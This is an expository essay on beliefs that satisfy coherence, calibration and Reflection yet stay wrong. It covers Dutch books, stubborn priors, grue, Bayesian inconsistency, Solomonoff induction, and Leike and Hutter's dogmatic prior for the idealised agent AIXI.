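# Pathological Beliefs That Coherence and Self-Reflection Do Not Rule Out

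## What coherence, calibration and reflection require

Philosophers and statisticians use coherence, calibration and Reflection to judge degrees of belief. An agent is coherent if its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. It is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It satisfies Reflection, a principle due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, if its present opinion agrees with the opinion it expects to hold later. These standards rule out much bad reasoning, but an agent can meet all three and still be convinced of something absurd.

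A belief is pathological, in the sense used here, if it is badly wrong or unsupported even though the agent who holds it meets the stated constraints. The examples come partly from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree, and partly from mathematical logic, since agents also have beliefs about numbers, proofs and their own reasoning.

### Credence and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three: no credence is negative; a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has credence 1; and if two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Coherent credences in a claim and its denial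 therefore add up to 1.

Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't. By her credences, a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains is worth 60 cents, and so is one that pays one dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both tickets at that price.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, price 60 cents | gains 40 cents | loses 60 cents |
| Ticket on no rain, price 60 cents | loses 60 cents | gains 40 cents |
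| Both tickets | loses 20 cents | loses 20 cents |

Each ticket looks fair to Ann because her expected gain from it is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 cents, but together the tickets lose her 20 cents whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together guarantee a loss. If Ann's two credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would reverse the trade, buying both tickets from her for 80 cents and collecting a dollar. According to the Dutch book theorem, any violation of the axioms exposes an agent to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss for an agent who obeys the axioms.

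Ann's loss is a symptom of her mistake, which is to price the two tickets at $1.20 when together they are worth exactly one dollar. She would be making the same mistake if she refused to bet, or if a generous bookmaker ran the same trades backwards and handed her a certain profit (the philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book"). Another argument for coherence, which James Joyce published in 1998, is based on accuracy instead of betting. The error of a credence is its squared distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Ann's total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in either weather. If she had put 0.5 on each, it would have been 0.50 in either weather, so she could have been sure of doing better without knowing what the weather would be.

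Neither argument counts against someone who has credence 0.99 that the moon is made of cheese and 0.01 that it is made of something else, because those credences sum to 1.

### Conditionalization and the prior

Coherence governs credences at a single moment. For change over time, most Bayesians add conditionalization: on learning some evidence, the agent replaces its credence in A with its earlier credence in A given that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the procedure as a matter of zeroing and rescaling. Say Ann, now coherent, distributes her credence over four possibilities:

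- falling barometer and rain: 0.3
- falling barometer and no rain: 0.1
- steady barometer and rain: 0.1
- steady barometer and no rain: 0.5

Her credence in rain is 0.4. She then sees the barometer fall. Both "steady" possibilities drop to 0, and she scales up the remaining two until they sum to 1, keeping their ratio of three to one. They become 0.75 and 0.25, so her credence in rain is now 0.75. (A possibility that starts at 0 stays there, since no amount of scaling raises a zero.)

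An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before the evidence arrives. Ann's conclusion depended almost entirely on her prior, as the barometer counted in favour of rain only because she already associated the two. Coherence and conditionalization did not require that association and would have allowed the opposite one.

To take the standard example, the two Bayesian rules do not require someone who has seen a hundred black ravens and no others to become more confident that the next raven will be black, though it seems they should. A case with two ravens shows why. Suppose an observer gives credence 0.1 to "both black", 0.1 to "both white", and 0.4 to each of the two mixed orders. The observer's credence that the second raven is black starts at 0.5. After the first turns out black, it falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. A second observer, who gives 0.4 to each uniform outcome and 0.1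 to each mixed one, also starts at 0.5, but the same observation raises their credence to 0.8. Both observers are coherent and conditionalize correctly.

Subjective Bayesians accept every coherent prior, including the perverse one, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias. Roughly, this means that an agent must spread its credence evenly unless it has a reason not to, but how to formulate the norm has long been controversial.

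### Calibration and Reflection

Calibration compares a forecaster's probabilities with what happens. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers a forecaster who assigns probabilities to a sequence of events. The forecaster is well calibrated if the long-run proportion of events that occur matches the probability assigned to them, so that 30% of the events given a probability of 30% occur. If it rains on 80 of the 100 days given a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is poorly calibrated, even if the forecasts are coherent.

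Reflection concerns an agent's opinions about its own later opinions. Van Fraassen proposed it in 1984. In symbols, with P₀ for credence now and P₁ for credence at some later time, it is the requirement that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x.

Reflection requires that, on the supposition that tomorrow I will have credence x in A, my credence in A today should be x. It follows, by averaging over the values that tomorrow's credence might take, that present credence should equal expected future credence. This second form matters most in what follows. If Ann thinks she is equally likely to have credence 0.8 or 0.2 in some claim tomorrow, she should have credence 0.5 in it today.

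*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) gives an example of a violation of reflection. A weather forecaster announces in the evening that there is a 50% chance of rain, but the forecaster's own manual implies that the morning update will be below 20%, whatever data come in overnight. Listeners can't treat the evening figure as the best available estimate of the morning figure, because anyone with the manual could predict that it is too high. Van Fraassen drew a weaker principle from the case, that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they may come to have. This principle also covers people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers. The paper's title refers to the best-known difficulty with reflection. Ulysses foresees that the Sirens' song will derange his judgment, so he would be foolish to adopt in advance the opinions he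 expects to have while listening to it.

Under mild assumptions, an agent who is certain that she will update by conditionalization satisfies Reflection, so the two requirements are usually met together. Neither determines her prior, and neither does coherence or calibration. Conditionalization, Reflection and coherence compare an agent's credences with her other credences, at one time or at two. Calibration compares credences with outcomes, but only in aggregate and only with recorded outcomes.

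A person can meet all these requirements and still hold a belief for no reason. Suppose a woman has credence 0.99 that an invisible, weightless planet shares the Earth's orbit. She has credence 0.01 that it doesn't, so she is coherent. No possible observation bears on the planet, so conditionalization leaves her credence at 0.99. She knows this, so she expects to have the same credence tomorrow, as Reflection requires. Her record of forecasting weather and football may be excellent, and her belief about the planet can't affect that record because no one ever finds out whether she is right.

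A related problem arises for coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. ("Fit" here means mutual support among beliefs, which is looser than obeying the probability axioms.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the classic isolation objection, which is that fit is purely internal to a system of beliefs, so it is unclear why it should be any guide to what lies outside. A close variant is that, for any system that fits together well, there are conceivably others that fit together equally well and contradict it, though there is only one world to describe. Most influential coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs that lie close to experience. Bayesians can reply similarly, since conditionalization gives evidence a special role, but the two raven-watchers had the same evidence and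 updated in opposite directions.

### Theories, proofs and models

Some pathological beliefs concern arithmetic and the agent's own proofs, and describing them requires a few terms from logic. In logic, a theory consists of axioms and everything that follows from them by fixed rules of inference. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a machine can check it line by line. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

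The usual example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the axioms hold. The intended model of PA is the ordinary sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. PA's axioms cannot exclude its nonstandard models, which also contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one.

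Logicians can code formulas and proofs as numbers, which turns claims about proofs into claims about arithmetic. One sentence in the language of PA therefore expresses the claim that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 states that no consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* cautions that the theorem only limits what one formal system can derive, so mathematicians may still establish the system's consistency by some other convincing argument. A theory's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that asserts its consistency.

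The theorem also gives an arithmetic counterpart to the moon-cheese man, a theory that is consistent but unsound. The theory is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is also consistent, even though the axiom is false.

Löb's theorem goes further. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* trace it to a question that Leon Henkin raised in 1952 and Martin Löb answered in 1955. If a sufficiently strong theory proves the sentence "if A is provable in this theory, then A", then it proves A itself. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove every sentence of that form, even though each one means only that a proof of A in the theory can be relied on. It proves only those where it already proves A, and there the sentence adds nothing. For example, if PA does not prove Goldbach's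 conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), then it does not prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true".

Gödel's result is the special case of Löb's theorem where A is "0 = 1". The claim that "0 = 1" is unprovable is equivalent to "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because 0 = 1 is false. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved this claim would also prove 0 = 1.

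The soundness schema consists of the sentence "if I can prove A, then A" for every A. Many logicians also call it "reflection", which is unfortunate because van Fraassen's reflection principle is a different claim, about credences.

### Permitted, forced, and corrected only in the limit

Pathological beliefs differ in how they stand to the constraints, and the difference matters for any attempt at a cure.

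The constraints permit some pathological beliefs without requiring them, so one agent can meet the constraints and hold such a belief while another meets them without it. Examples include the invisible planet and the prior of an observer who comes to expect a white raven because of seeing black ones. The natural remedy is to add a condition that excludes these priors, but it is hard to find one that doesn't also exclude sensible priors or require more computation than any agent can do.

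Other beliefs are forced on every agent that meets the constraints, whether or not it has grounds for them. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. For a forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast, this expectation amounts to near-certainty about the long run, however bad the forecasts are. The perverse raven-watcher, whose forecasts have all been wrong so far, is as sure of being calibrated in the long run as the best meteorologist is. Dawid wrote of the theorem's "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". Adding a constraint cannot remove a forced belief, since whatever follows from a set of constraints still follows when the set grows. Removing the belief would require giving up or weakening an existing constraint.

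Coherence also forces a belief in some cases of self-doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. Suppose she knows that her credence in the diagnosis is above 0.99. She might sensibly want to add that there is at least a 5% chance that she is highly confident and wrong, but she can't do so coherently. Because she is certain that she is highly confident, her credence in "highly confident and wrong" equals her credence in "wrong", which is below 0.01. Andy Egan and Adam Elga accept a similar result for the starker case of an "anti-expert", a person whose opinion on some question is wrong. On their view, evidence of anti-expertise should lead someone to believe that she has been an anti-expert, and so to revise her opinion, but not to believe that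 she is one now. Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the entry, objects that if a person ascribes the failing only to her past self, she has no reason to revise her opinion now. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because coherence limits which opinions the doctor may hold together but doesn't settle whether the lost sleep should change her mind.

The remaining grade consists of errors that the constraints correct only in the infinite limit. It arises because no agent with finite time to think can be fully coherent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from everything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent agent must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. A weaker requirement is that credences become coherent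 as thinking time grows without end, but this puts no bound on the mistakes an agent makes along the way. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program whose output on a certain input might be 0 or 1. An agent could give credence 1 to both answers until it can run the program, and still be coherent in the limit.

Their own proposal, the logical inductor, is a sequence of credences in logical sentences that no efficient trader with limited risk can exploit without bound. It has many properties that coherence in the limit does not guarantee. They acknowledge, though, that these properties hold either asymptotically, with poor bounds on how soon, or only in the limit itself. An agent that has to act by a given date therefore has no assurance that its credences will have been corrected by then.

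## Coherent beliefs that evidence cannot correct

An agent with unlimited time to think would avoid the errors that come from unfinished calculation, but it would still need a prior. Some priors keep an agent wrong however much it observes, and others let it recover only after a very long time. The agents in this section are all coherent and update by conditionalization.

### Four stubborn priors

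The simplest case is a credence of zero, which conditionalization can't raise. In Bayes' rule, the old credence in H is a factor in the new one:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Evidence cannot lower a credence of 1 either, because the denial then has a credence of 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to reserve credences of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

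An agent can easily break the rule by accident. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) considers an agent that treats ravens as random draws from an infinite population. An unknown fraction θ of the population is black, and the agent spreads its prior evenly over the values of θ from 0 to 1. The hypothesis that all ravens are black is the single point θ = 1, which has prior probability 0 under an even spread. After a million black ravens, the agent is nearly certain that more than 99.9% of ravens are black, but its credence that all of them are is still 0. One repair is to put half the prior on θ = 1 and spread the rest evenly. Hutter shows that n black ravens in a row then raise the agent's credence in the hypothesis to (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 101/102 after a hundred ravens.

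No prior can extend that repair to every value of θ. At most ten mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a credence of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. So only countably many can have positive credence, but θ has uncountably many possible values. The values left out can matter a great deal. In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (2018), an agent is sure that a coin favours either heads or tails when the coin is fair. Suppose the agent considers only two chances of heads, 60% and 40%, and starts with equal credence in each. Each head multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, a surplus of a hundred heads or tails is quite ordinary. It produces odds of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, to 1, which leaves the agent almost certain of one of the two false hypotheses.

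An agent also cannot learn from a prior that seems perfectly open-minded, one that gives equal credence to all sequences of heads and tails of the same length. Suppose the first 100 tosses all land heads. Two sequences of 101 tosses begin that way, one ending in a head and one in a tail, so the agent's credence that the next toss lands heads is still 1/2. Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher who tried to derive induction from logic, considered this weighting in 1950 and rejected it because nobody who used it could learn from experience. It is in effect the prior of someone who is already certain that the coin is fair. Laplace's rule, by contrast, gives the next head a credence of (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), or 101/102 after 100 heads in 100 tosses. Hutter derives this rule from a prior that is also even, but over the coin's possible biases rather than over sequences.

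An agent can also learn backwards. Suppose its credence in heads on the next toss is (tails + 1)/(tosses + 2), counting the tosses so far. After 100 heads, this is 1/102. This counter-inductive rule is a version of the gambler's fallacy, but it is coherent. Any rule that gives a credence in heads and tails on the next toss after each finite run, with the two summing to 1, determines coherent credences in longer runs by multiplication. Under the counter-inductive rule, two heads get 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and a head followed by a tail gets 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. These add up to 1/2, the credence in an initial head. In the same way, the credences in the two continuations of any run add up to the credence in the run itself, and the probability axioms require nothing more. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes the general correspondence between prediction rules and probability measures.

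| Prior | Credence in a 101st head after 100 heads | Credence beforehand in 100 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 101/102 | 1/101 |
| Equal weight for all sequences | 1/2 | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Counter-inductive rule | 1/102 | about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ |

The counter-inductive agent thought a run of 100 heads was almost impossible, and then it happened. A person might rethink the prior because of this, but conditionalization includes no step for doing so.

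The mildest case is a prior that is tiny but positive. Suppose an agent gives a true hypothesis odds of 1 to 10³⁰, and each observation favours the hypothesis two to one. Each observation then doubles the odds, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the agent reaches even odds after about 100 observations. Ten more bring the odds to about a thousand to one in favour. This quick correction depends on a steady supply of informative evidence. The axioms also allow an agent to start at odds of 1 to 10^1,000,000, in which case it would need over three million such observations to reach even odds.

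### Grue

Nobody reasons by the counter-inductive rule, so one might hope to ban it by requiring agents to expect the future to resemble the past. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this requirement is empty until someone says in which respects. In the version in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), "grue" means green until 2020 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" means the reverse. Before 2020, every emerald anyone had found was green, and every one was also grue. Projecting "green" into the future gives green emeralds, and projecting "grue" gives blue ones. It doesn't help to say that "green" is the simpler word, because to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" means grue until 2020 and bleen thereafter. (Emeralds did not turn blue in 2020, but a later date restores the problem.)

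The coin example shows the exact connection with priors. Call a toss "grue" if it is among the first 100 and lands heads, or comes later and lands tails. After 100 heads in 100 tosses, an agent who applies Laplace's rule to grueness has seen only grue tosses, so it gives credence 101/102 to the next toss being grue, which means tails. Its credence in heads is 1/102, the same as the counter-inductive agent's. It can recover because later heads count as non-grue, but it needs another 100 heads in a row to bring its credence in heads back to 1/2.

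### Full support

Cromwell's rule suggests a first condition, that the prior should rule nothing out. Most single values of a continuous quantity, such as a coin's bias, must have credence zero, so full support means that every interval of possible values gets some weight. This is enough for coins. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, state that if the tosses are independent with a fixed bias, the agent's credence concentrates around the true bias in the long run exactly when the prior gives positive weight to every interval around that bias. The same holds for a die, or for any process with finitely many outcomes.

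The guarantee fails when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), Freedman considers independent draws from an unknown distribution over the positive integers. Each hypothesis is a complete distribution, and two hypotheses are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to the first several integers. In one example, which Diaconis and Freedman retell, the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, like the number of tosses it takes to get a head from a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. Freedman built a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, but with probability 1 the agent becomes certain that the parameter is 3/4. The agent therefore grows surer that the average draw is 1⅓, when it is actually 4. Freedman proved that the wrong answer can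 be any distribution, provided the true one gives positive probability to infinitely many integers.

A simplified construction shows how this can happen. Half the prior is on the wrong distribution, and the other half is spread over copies of the true one, each cut off at a different largest integer: 1, 2, 3 and so on. Copies with high enough cut-offs are arbitrarily close to the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive weight. But each copy gives probability zero to integers beyond its cut-off, so each draw rules out every copy with a lower cut-off. If the copies' weights shrink fast enough, the remaining ones always started with so little weight that their better fit never makes up for it. The wrong distribution fits badly but allows every integer, so no draw rules it out, and the posterior concentrates on it. Freedman's explanation is that an agent sees only finitely many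 of the possible values but must draw conclusions about all of them, so a strong prejudice about the tail of the distribution can be fatal.

In 1965 Freedman went further and showed that, for most pairs of a prior and a true distribution, the agent does not converge on the truth. "Most" is meant topologically, in that the pairs for which the agent does converge form a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Joseph Doob had already proved that the true distributions for which the agent fails to converge have probability zero under the agent's own prior. The two theorems are compatible because they define rarity differently, and Doob's definition depends on the prior, so only someone who already trusts the prior can take reassurance from his result.

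Bayesian statisticians tended to answer that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman replied with an example that used standard components. The task is to estimate a fixed quantity from repeated measurements, each equal to the quantity plus a random error drawn from an unknown symmetric distribution. The quantity has a normal prior, and the error distribution has a Dirichlet prior, a common choice for unknown distributions, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution and made symmetric. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate never settles. At large sample sizes it is near one wrong value about half the time and near its mirror image the other half, while the ordinary average of the measurements converges to the right answer. Diaconis and Freedman concluded that in problems with very many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how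 much data you have".

Freedman described a family of priors for the infinite die, the tail-free priors, that avoid this failure and converge to the truth whatever it is. One such prior is built by breaking a stick of length 1 at a random point. The length of the first piece is the probability of the integer 1, the remainder is broken again for the integer 2, and so on, with independent breaks. An agent can choose almost any opinions about finitely many integers and use stick-breaking for the rest. The drawback is that its opinions about the tail then come from a mathematical device. Tail-free priors also don't always work for other problems. Dirichlet priors are tail-free and work for the infinite die, but they fail in the measurement problem.

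### Exchangeability

A different condition is exchangeability, which requires the credence in a sequence to depend only on how many heads and tails it contains. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) states Bruno de Finetti's theorem about this condition in general form. By the theorem, an agent whose credences are exchangeable over an unlimited series of tosses reasons exactly as if the coin had a fixed unknown bias and the agent had a prior over that bias. For such an agent, a head can never make the next head less likely, so the condition excludes counter-induction. The rule above is not exchangeable, since it gives 1/8 to head, head, tail and 1/6 to head, tail, head.

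The word "unlimited" matters because some credences are exchangeable for two ravens but cannot be extended to an endless series and stay exchangeable. The perverse raven-watcher of the previous section had such credences, giving 0.4 to each mixed order. Two ravens could be like two cards drawn from a small pack, where drawing a black card leaves fewer black cards for the next draw.

Exchangeability still allows Carnap's equal weighting, which amounts to putting all of the prior on a bias of 1/2. It also rules out many sensible priors. If a coin alternates between heads and tails for a thousand tosses, an agent with exchangeable credences can't learn the pattern, because it considers only the total numbers of heads and tails. Laplace's rule therefore gives heads on the next toss a credence of 1/2. Whether credences are exchangeable also depends on the vocabulary used to describe the tosses.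 The agent who applied Laplace's rule to grueness has exchangeable credences about whether tosses are grue, but not about whether they land heads.

### Agreement on what is possible

Subjective Bayesians often appeal to a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Suppose two agents with priors P and Q watch the same sequence. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states that if this condition holds, the two agents' predictions for the entire future become arbitrarily close with Q-probability 1. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, this also happens with P-probability 1.

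Two such agents may still come to agree on false predictions, unless one of the measures is the true process. If Q is the true process, an agent's predictions become accurate as long as its prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under Q. But this is a strong requirement, and the agent can't check it. For example, suppose an agent uses Laplace's rule to predict the tosses of a fair coin. The long-run frequency of heads will be exactly 1/2, but the agent starts with its credence spread evenly over all frequencies, so it gives that outcome probability zero and always will. Absolute continuity therefore fails, even though the agent's forecast for the next toss converges to 1/2. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that predictions about the near future can merge, at nearly all times, under conditions weaker than absolute continuity. This kind of merging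 would be good enough for most practical purposes.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied the idea to repeated games. They concluded that players whose priors agree on what is possible will eventually agree about the future course of play, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) recount in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. A simple sufficient condition is that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. Players learn only about play that occurs, so they may remain wrong about moves that nobody tries.

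A grain of truth is a stronger condition than full support in Freedman's sense. In the construction with the cut-off copies, the prior put weight arbitrarily close to the truth but none on the truth itself. An agent that gave the truth any positive weight would have recovered.

### The mixture bound

How fast the agent recovers depends on the weight w that its prior ξ gives to the true process μ. The prior is a weighted average of hypotheses that include μ. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* derives a bound on the agent's errors that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1978 work.

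1. For every sequence x, ξ(x) is w × μ(x) plus terms that are zero or more. So ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x), and therefore ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w).
2. The probability of a sequence is the product of its one-step probabilities, so the logarithm in step 1 is a sum with one term for each step. If the true chance of a head at some step is y and the agent's credence is z, the expected value of that step's term is y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)), the relative entropy. The expected total of these relative entropies is at most ln(1/w).
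3. Each relative entropy is at least 2(y − z)². Dividing by 2 shows that the expected total of the squared errors (y − z)², over the whole infinite future, is at most ln(1/w)/2.

With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is 100 × 0.693/2, or about 35. The agent can expect no more than 139 forecasts that are off by 0.5 or more, and about 3,500 at most that are off by 0.1 or more. That is a good guarantee for an agent whose prior odds on the truth were roughly 1 to 10³⁰. But the bound doesn't limit when the errors come, and it holds only if the truth is among the hypotheses.

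### Weighting by simplicity

In 1964 Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to give some weight to every truth that a computer could find. It is a universal mixture, which is a weighted average over all computable hypotheses. The standard version also includes some hypotheses that computers can only approximate. Each hypothesis gets weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it on a chosen universal machine (one that can run any program). A hypothesis with a 100-bit program gets weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which gives the bound of 35. "All ravens are black", a fair coin and the alternating sequence that an exchangeable agent can't detect all get substantial weight. Hutter argues that no other reasonable computable choice of weights gives an essentially better bound.

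However, no computer can use the prior. Sterkenburg gives a short form of an argument that Hilary Putnam made against Carnap in 1963. For any computable rule that predicts coin tosses, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step an outcome to which the rule gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the rule is, but the rule never learns to predict it. For Laplace's rule, the procedure can produce a sequence that alternates between heads and tails forever. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable pattern. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this only because it is uncomputable, and any program that approximates it loses the guarantee.

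A further objection is that the weights depend on the choice of machine, just as the predictions about emeralds depended on the choice between "green" and "grue". Given an ordinary universal machine and an absurd hypothesis, one can design a new machine that generates predictions from the absurd hypothesis whenever its input begins with a 0, and runs the old machine on the rest of the input whenever it begins with a thousand 1s. The new machine is also universal, but it gives the absurd hypothesis half of the total prior weight and reduces the weight of every sensible hypothesis by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

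The traditional reply is an invariance theorem, under which switching machines changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) quotes the usual view that the choice of machine is mostly irrelevant, because most theorems in the field hold only up to such a constant. In the example the constant is 1,000 bits, which raises the bound on total squared error by about 347. The bound is still finite, so the agent still converges. But a designer can make the constant as large as they like. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that if the shortest program is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors in the first m predictions.

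Hutter argued in 2007 that the constants are of reasonable size for natural machines. This is plausible for the programming languages people use, but it requires an account of "natural", and in 2015 he and Leike wrote that no answer was in sight. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a common reference and treat their preferred languages as programs for it. An agreement would make the constants public and small, but it would not show that the machine was the right one, since speakers of grue could reach an agreement of their own.

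*Realism about the external world* (2026) applies a stricter standard, counting a claim as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. This makes the absurd machine harmless but leaves very few predictions. Sterkenburg notes that the probabilities two machines assign to the same finite sequence can differ by any ratio, so the remaining predictions concern the long run rather than the next toss. Averaging over machines also fails. Young proves that a mixture of the priors from all universal machines is itself the prior from some universal machine, so one still has to choose the weights for the average.

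Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the theory. The derivation of the bound doesn't use it and requires only that w be positive. Simplicity determines which truths an agent learns quickly, and this varies with the machine.

### Subjective and objective Bayesians

Subjective Bayesians accept that coherence does not rule out such beliefs. On their view, which Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Leonard Savage, a prior expresses a person's inductive assumptions, which nothing can justify absolutely. The counter-inductive agent is then mistaken about coins but not irrational. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) explains why this seemed tolerable: convergence theorems suggest that the choice of prior will not matter much in the long run, so subjectivists focus on how opinions change. However, the theorems guarantee convergence only with probability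 1 according to the agent's own prior, and the counter-inductive agent has that guarantee too.

Objective Bayesians spread credence evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. After 100 heads in a row, an even spread over sequences gives another head a credence of 1/2, while an even spread over biases gives it 101/102. In Hutter's example, the credence that the first raven is black is 1/2 if the observer sorts ravens into black and not black, but 1/3 if the observer sorts them into black, white and coloured. Hutter defends Solomonoff's prior partly because simple regroupings like this change its weights by no more than a constant factor, but the size of that factor depends on the machine.

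Diaconis and Freedman were on different sides, since Diaconis was a subjectivist and Freedman had once believed in objective probability models. They argued that subjectivists should care about convergence too. They proved that, under mild conditions, a prior converges on the truth, whatever the truth is, if and only if every other Bayesian is certain that their predictions will eventually agree with those of someone who holds that prior. They also recommended a test they called the "what if" method. Before using a prior, the statistician invents some data, computes what the prior would lead them to believe, and revises the prior if the result looks unacceptable. The test would lead a statistician to reject the prior in the measurement problem, because no statistician wants an estimate that swings between two wrong values. It would not change the mind of a committed counter-inductivist, who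 would imagine 100 heads in a row, compute a credence of 1/102 in another head, and find that reasonable.

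## False fears that an agent never tests

The agents in the previous section watched ravens and coins that they could not influence. An agent that acts chooses part of its own evidence, and its choices can keep a false belief from ever being tested. Full support does not prevent this. The agent in this section's main example never recovers from its false belief, even though it gives positive weight to the truth itself, which would be enough for recovery if it were only watching.

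### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action. AIXI's prior is a universal mixture of environments. AIXI conditionalizes on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight. Theorists scale these totals, called values, so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1.

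No computer can run AIXI, but it is still a theoretical standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter score, which measures intelligence as an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones.

AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take are not guaranteed to converge.

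### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter exploit this gap. Their construction has three steps.

1. Choose any computable policy π, however bad, any universal mixture ξ and a small positive number ε.
2. Define an environment ν that gives observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν pays 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
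3. Build a new prior ξ′ that weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. The shares are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

The new prior is still universal, because ξ gives positive weight to every computable environment and ξ′ gives positive weight to ξ.

Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities. ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π, so the odds between them don't change, however long it does so. The agent still learns normally about what it observes, but it could get evidence against hell only by deviating from π.

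According to the theorem, if the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing under ξ is greater than ε, then π's next action is the only optimal one under ξ′. In the proof, continuing is worth the same under ν as under ξ, which is more than ε. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent will therefore deviate only if it expects almost nothing from continuing with π.

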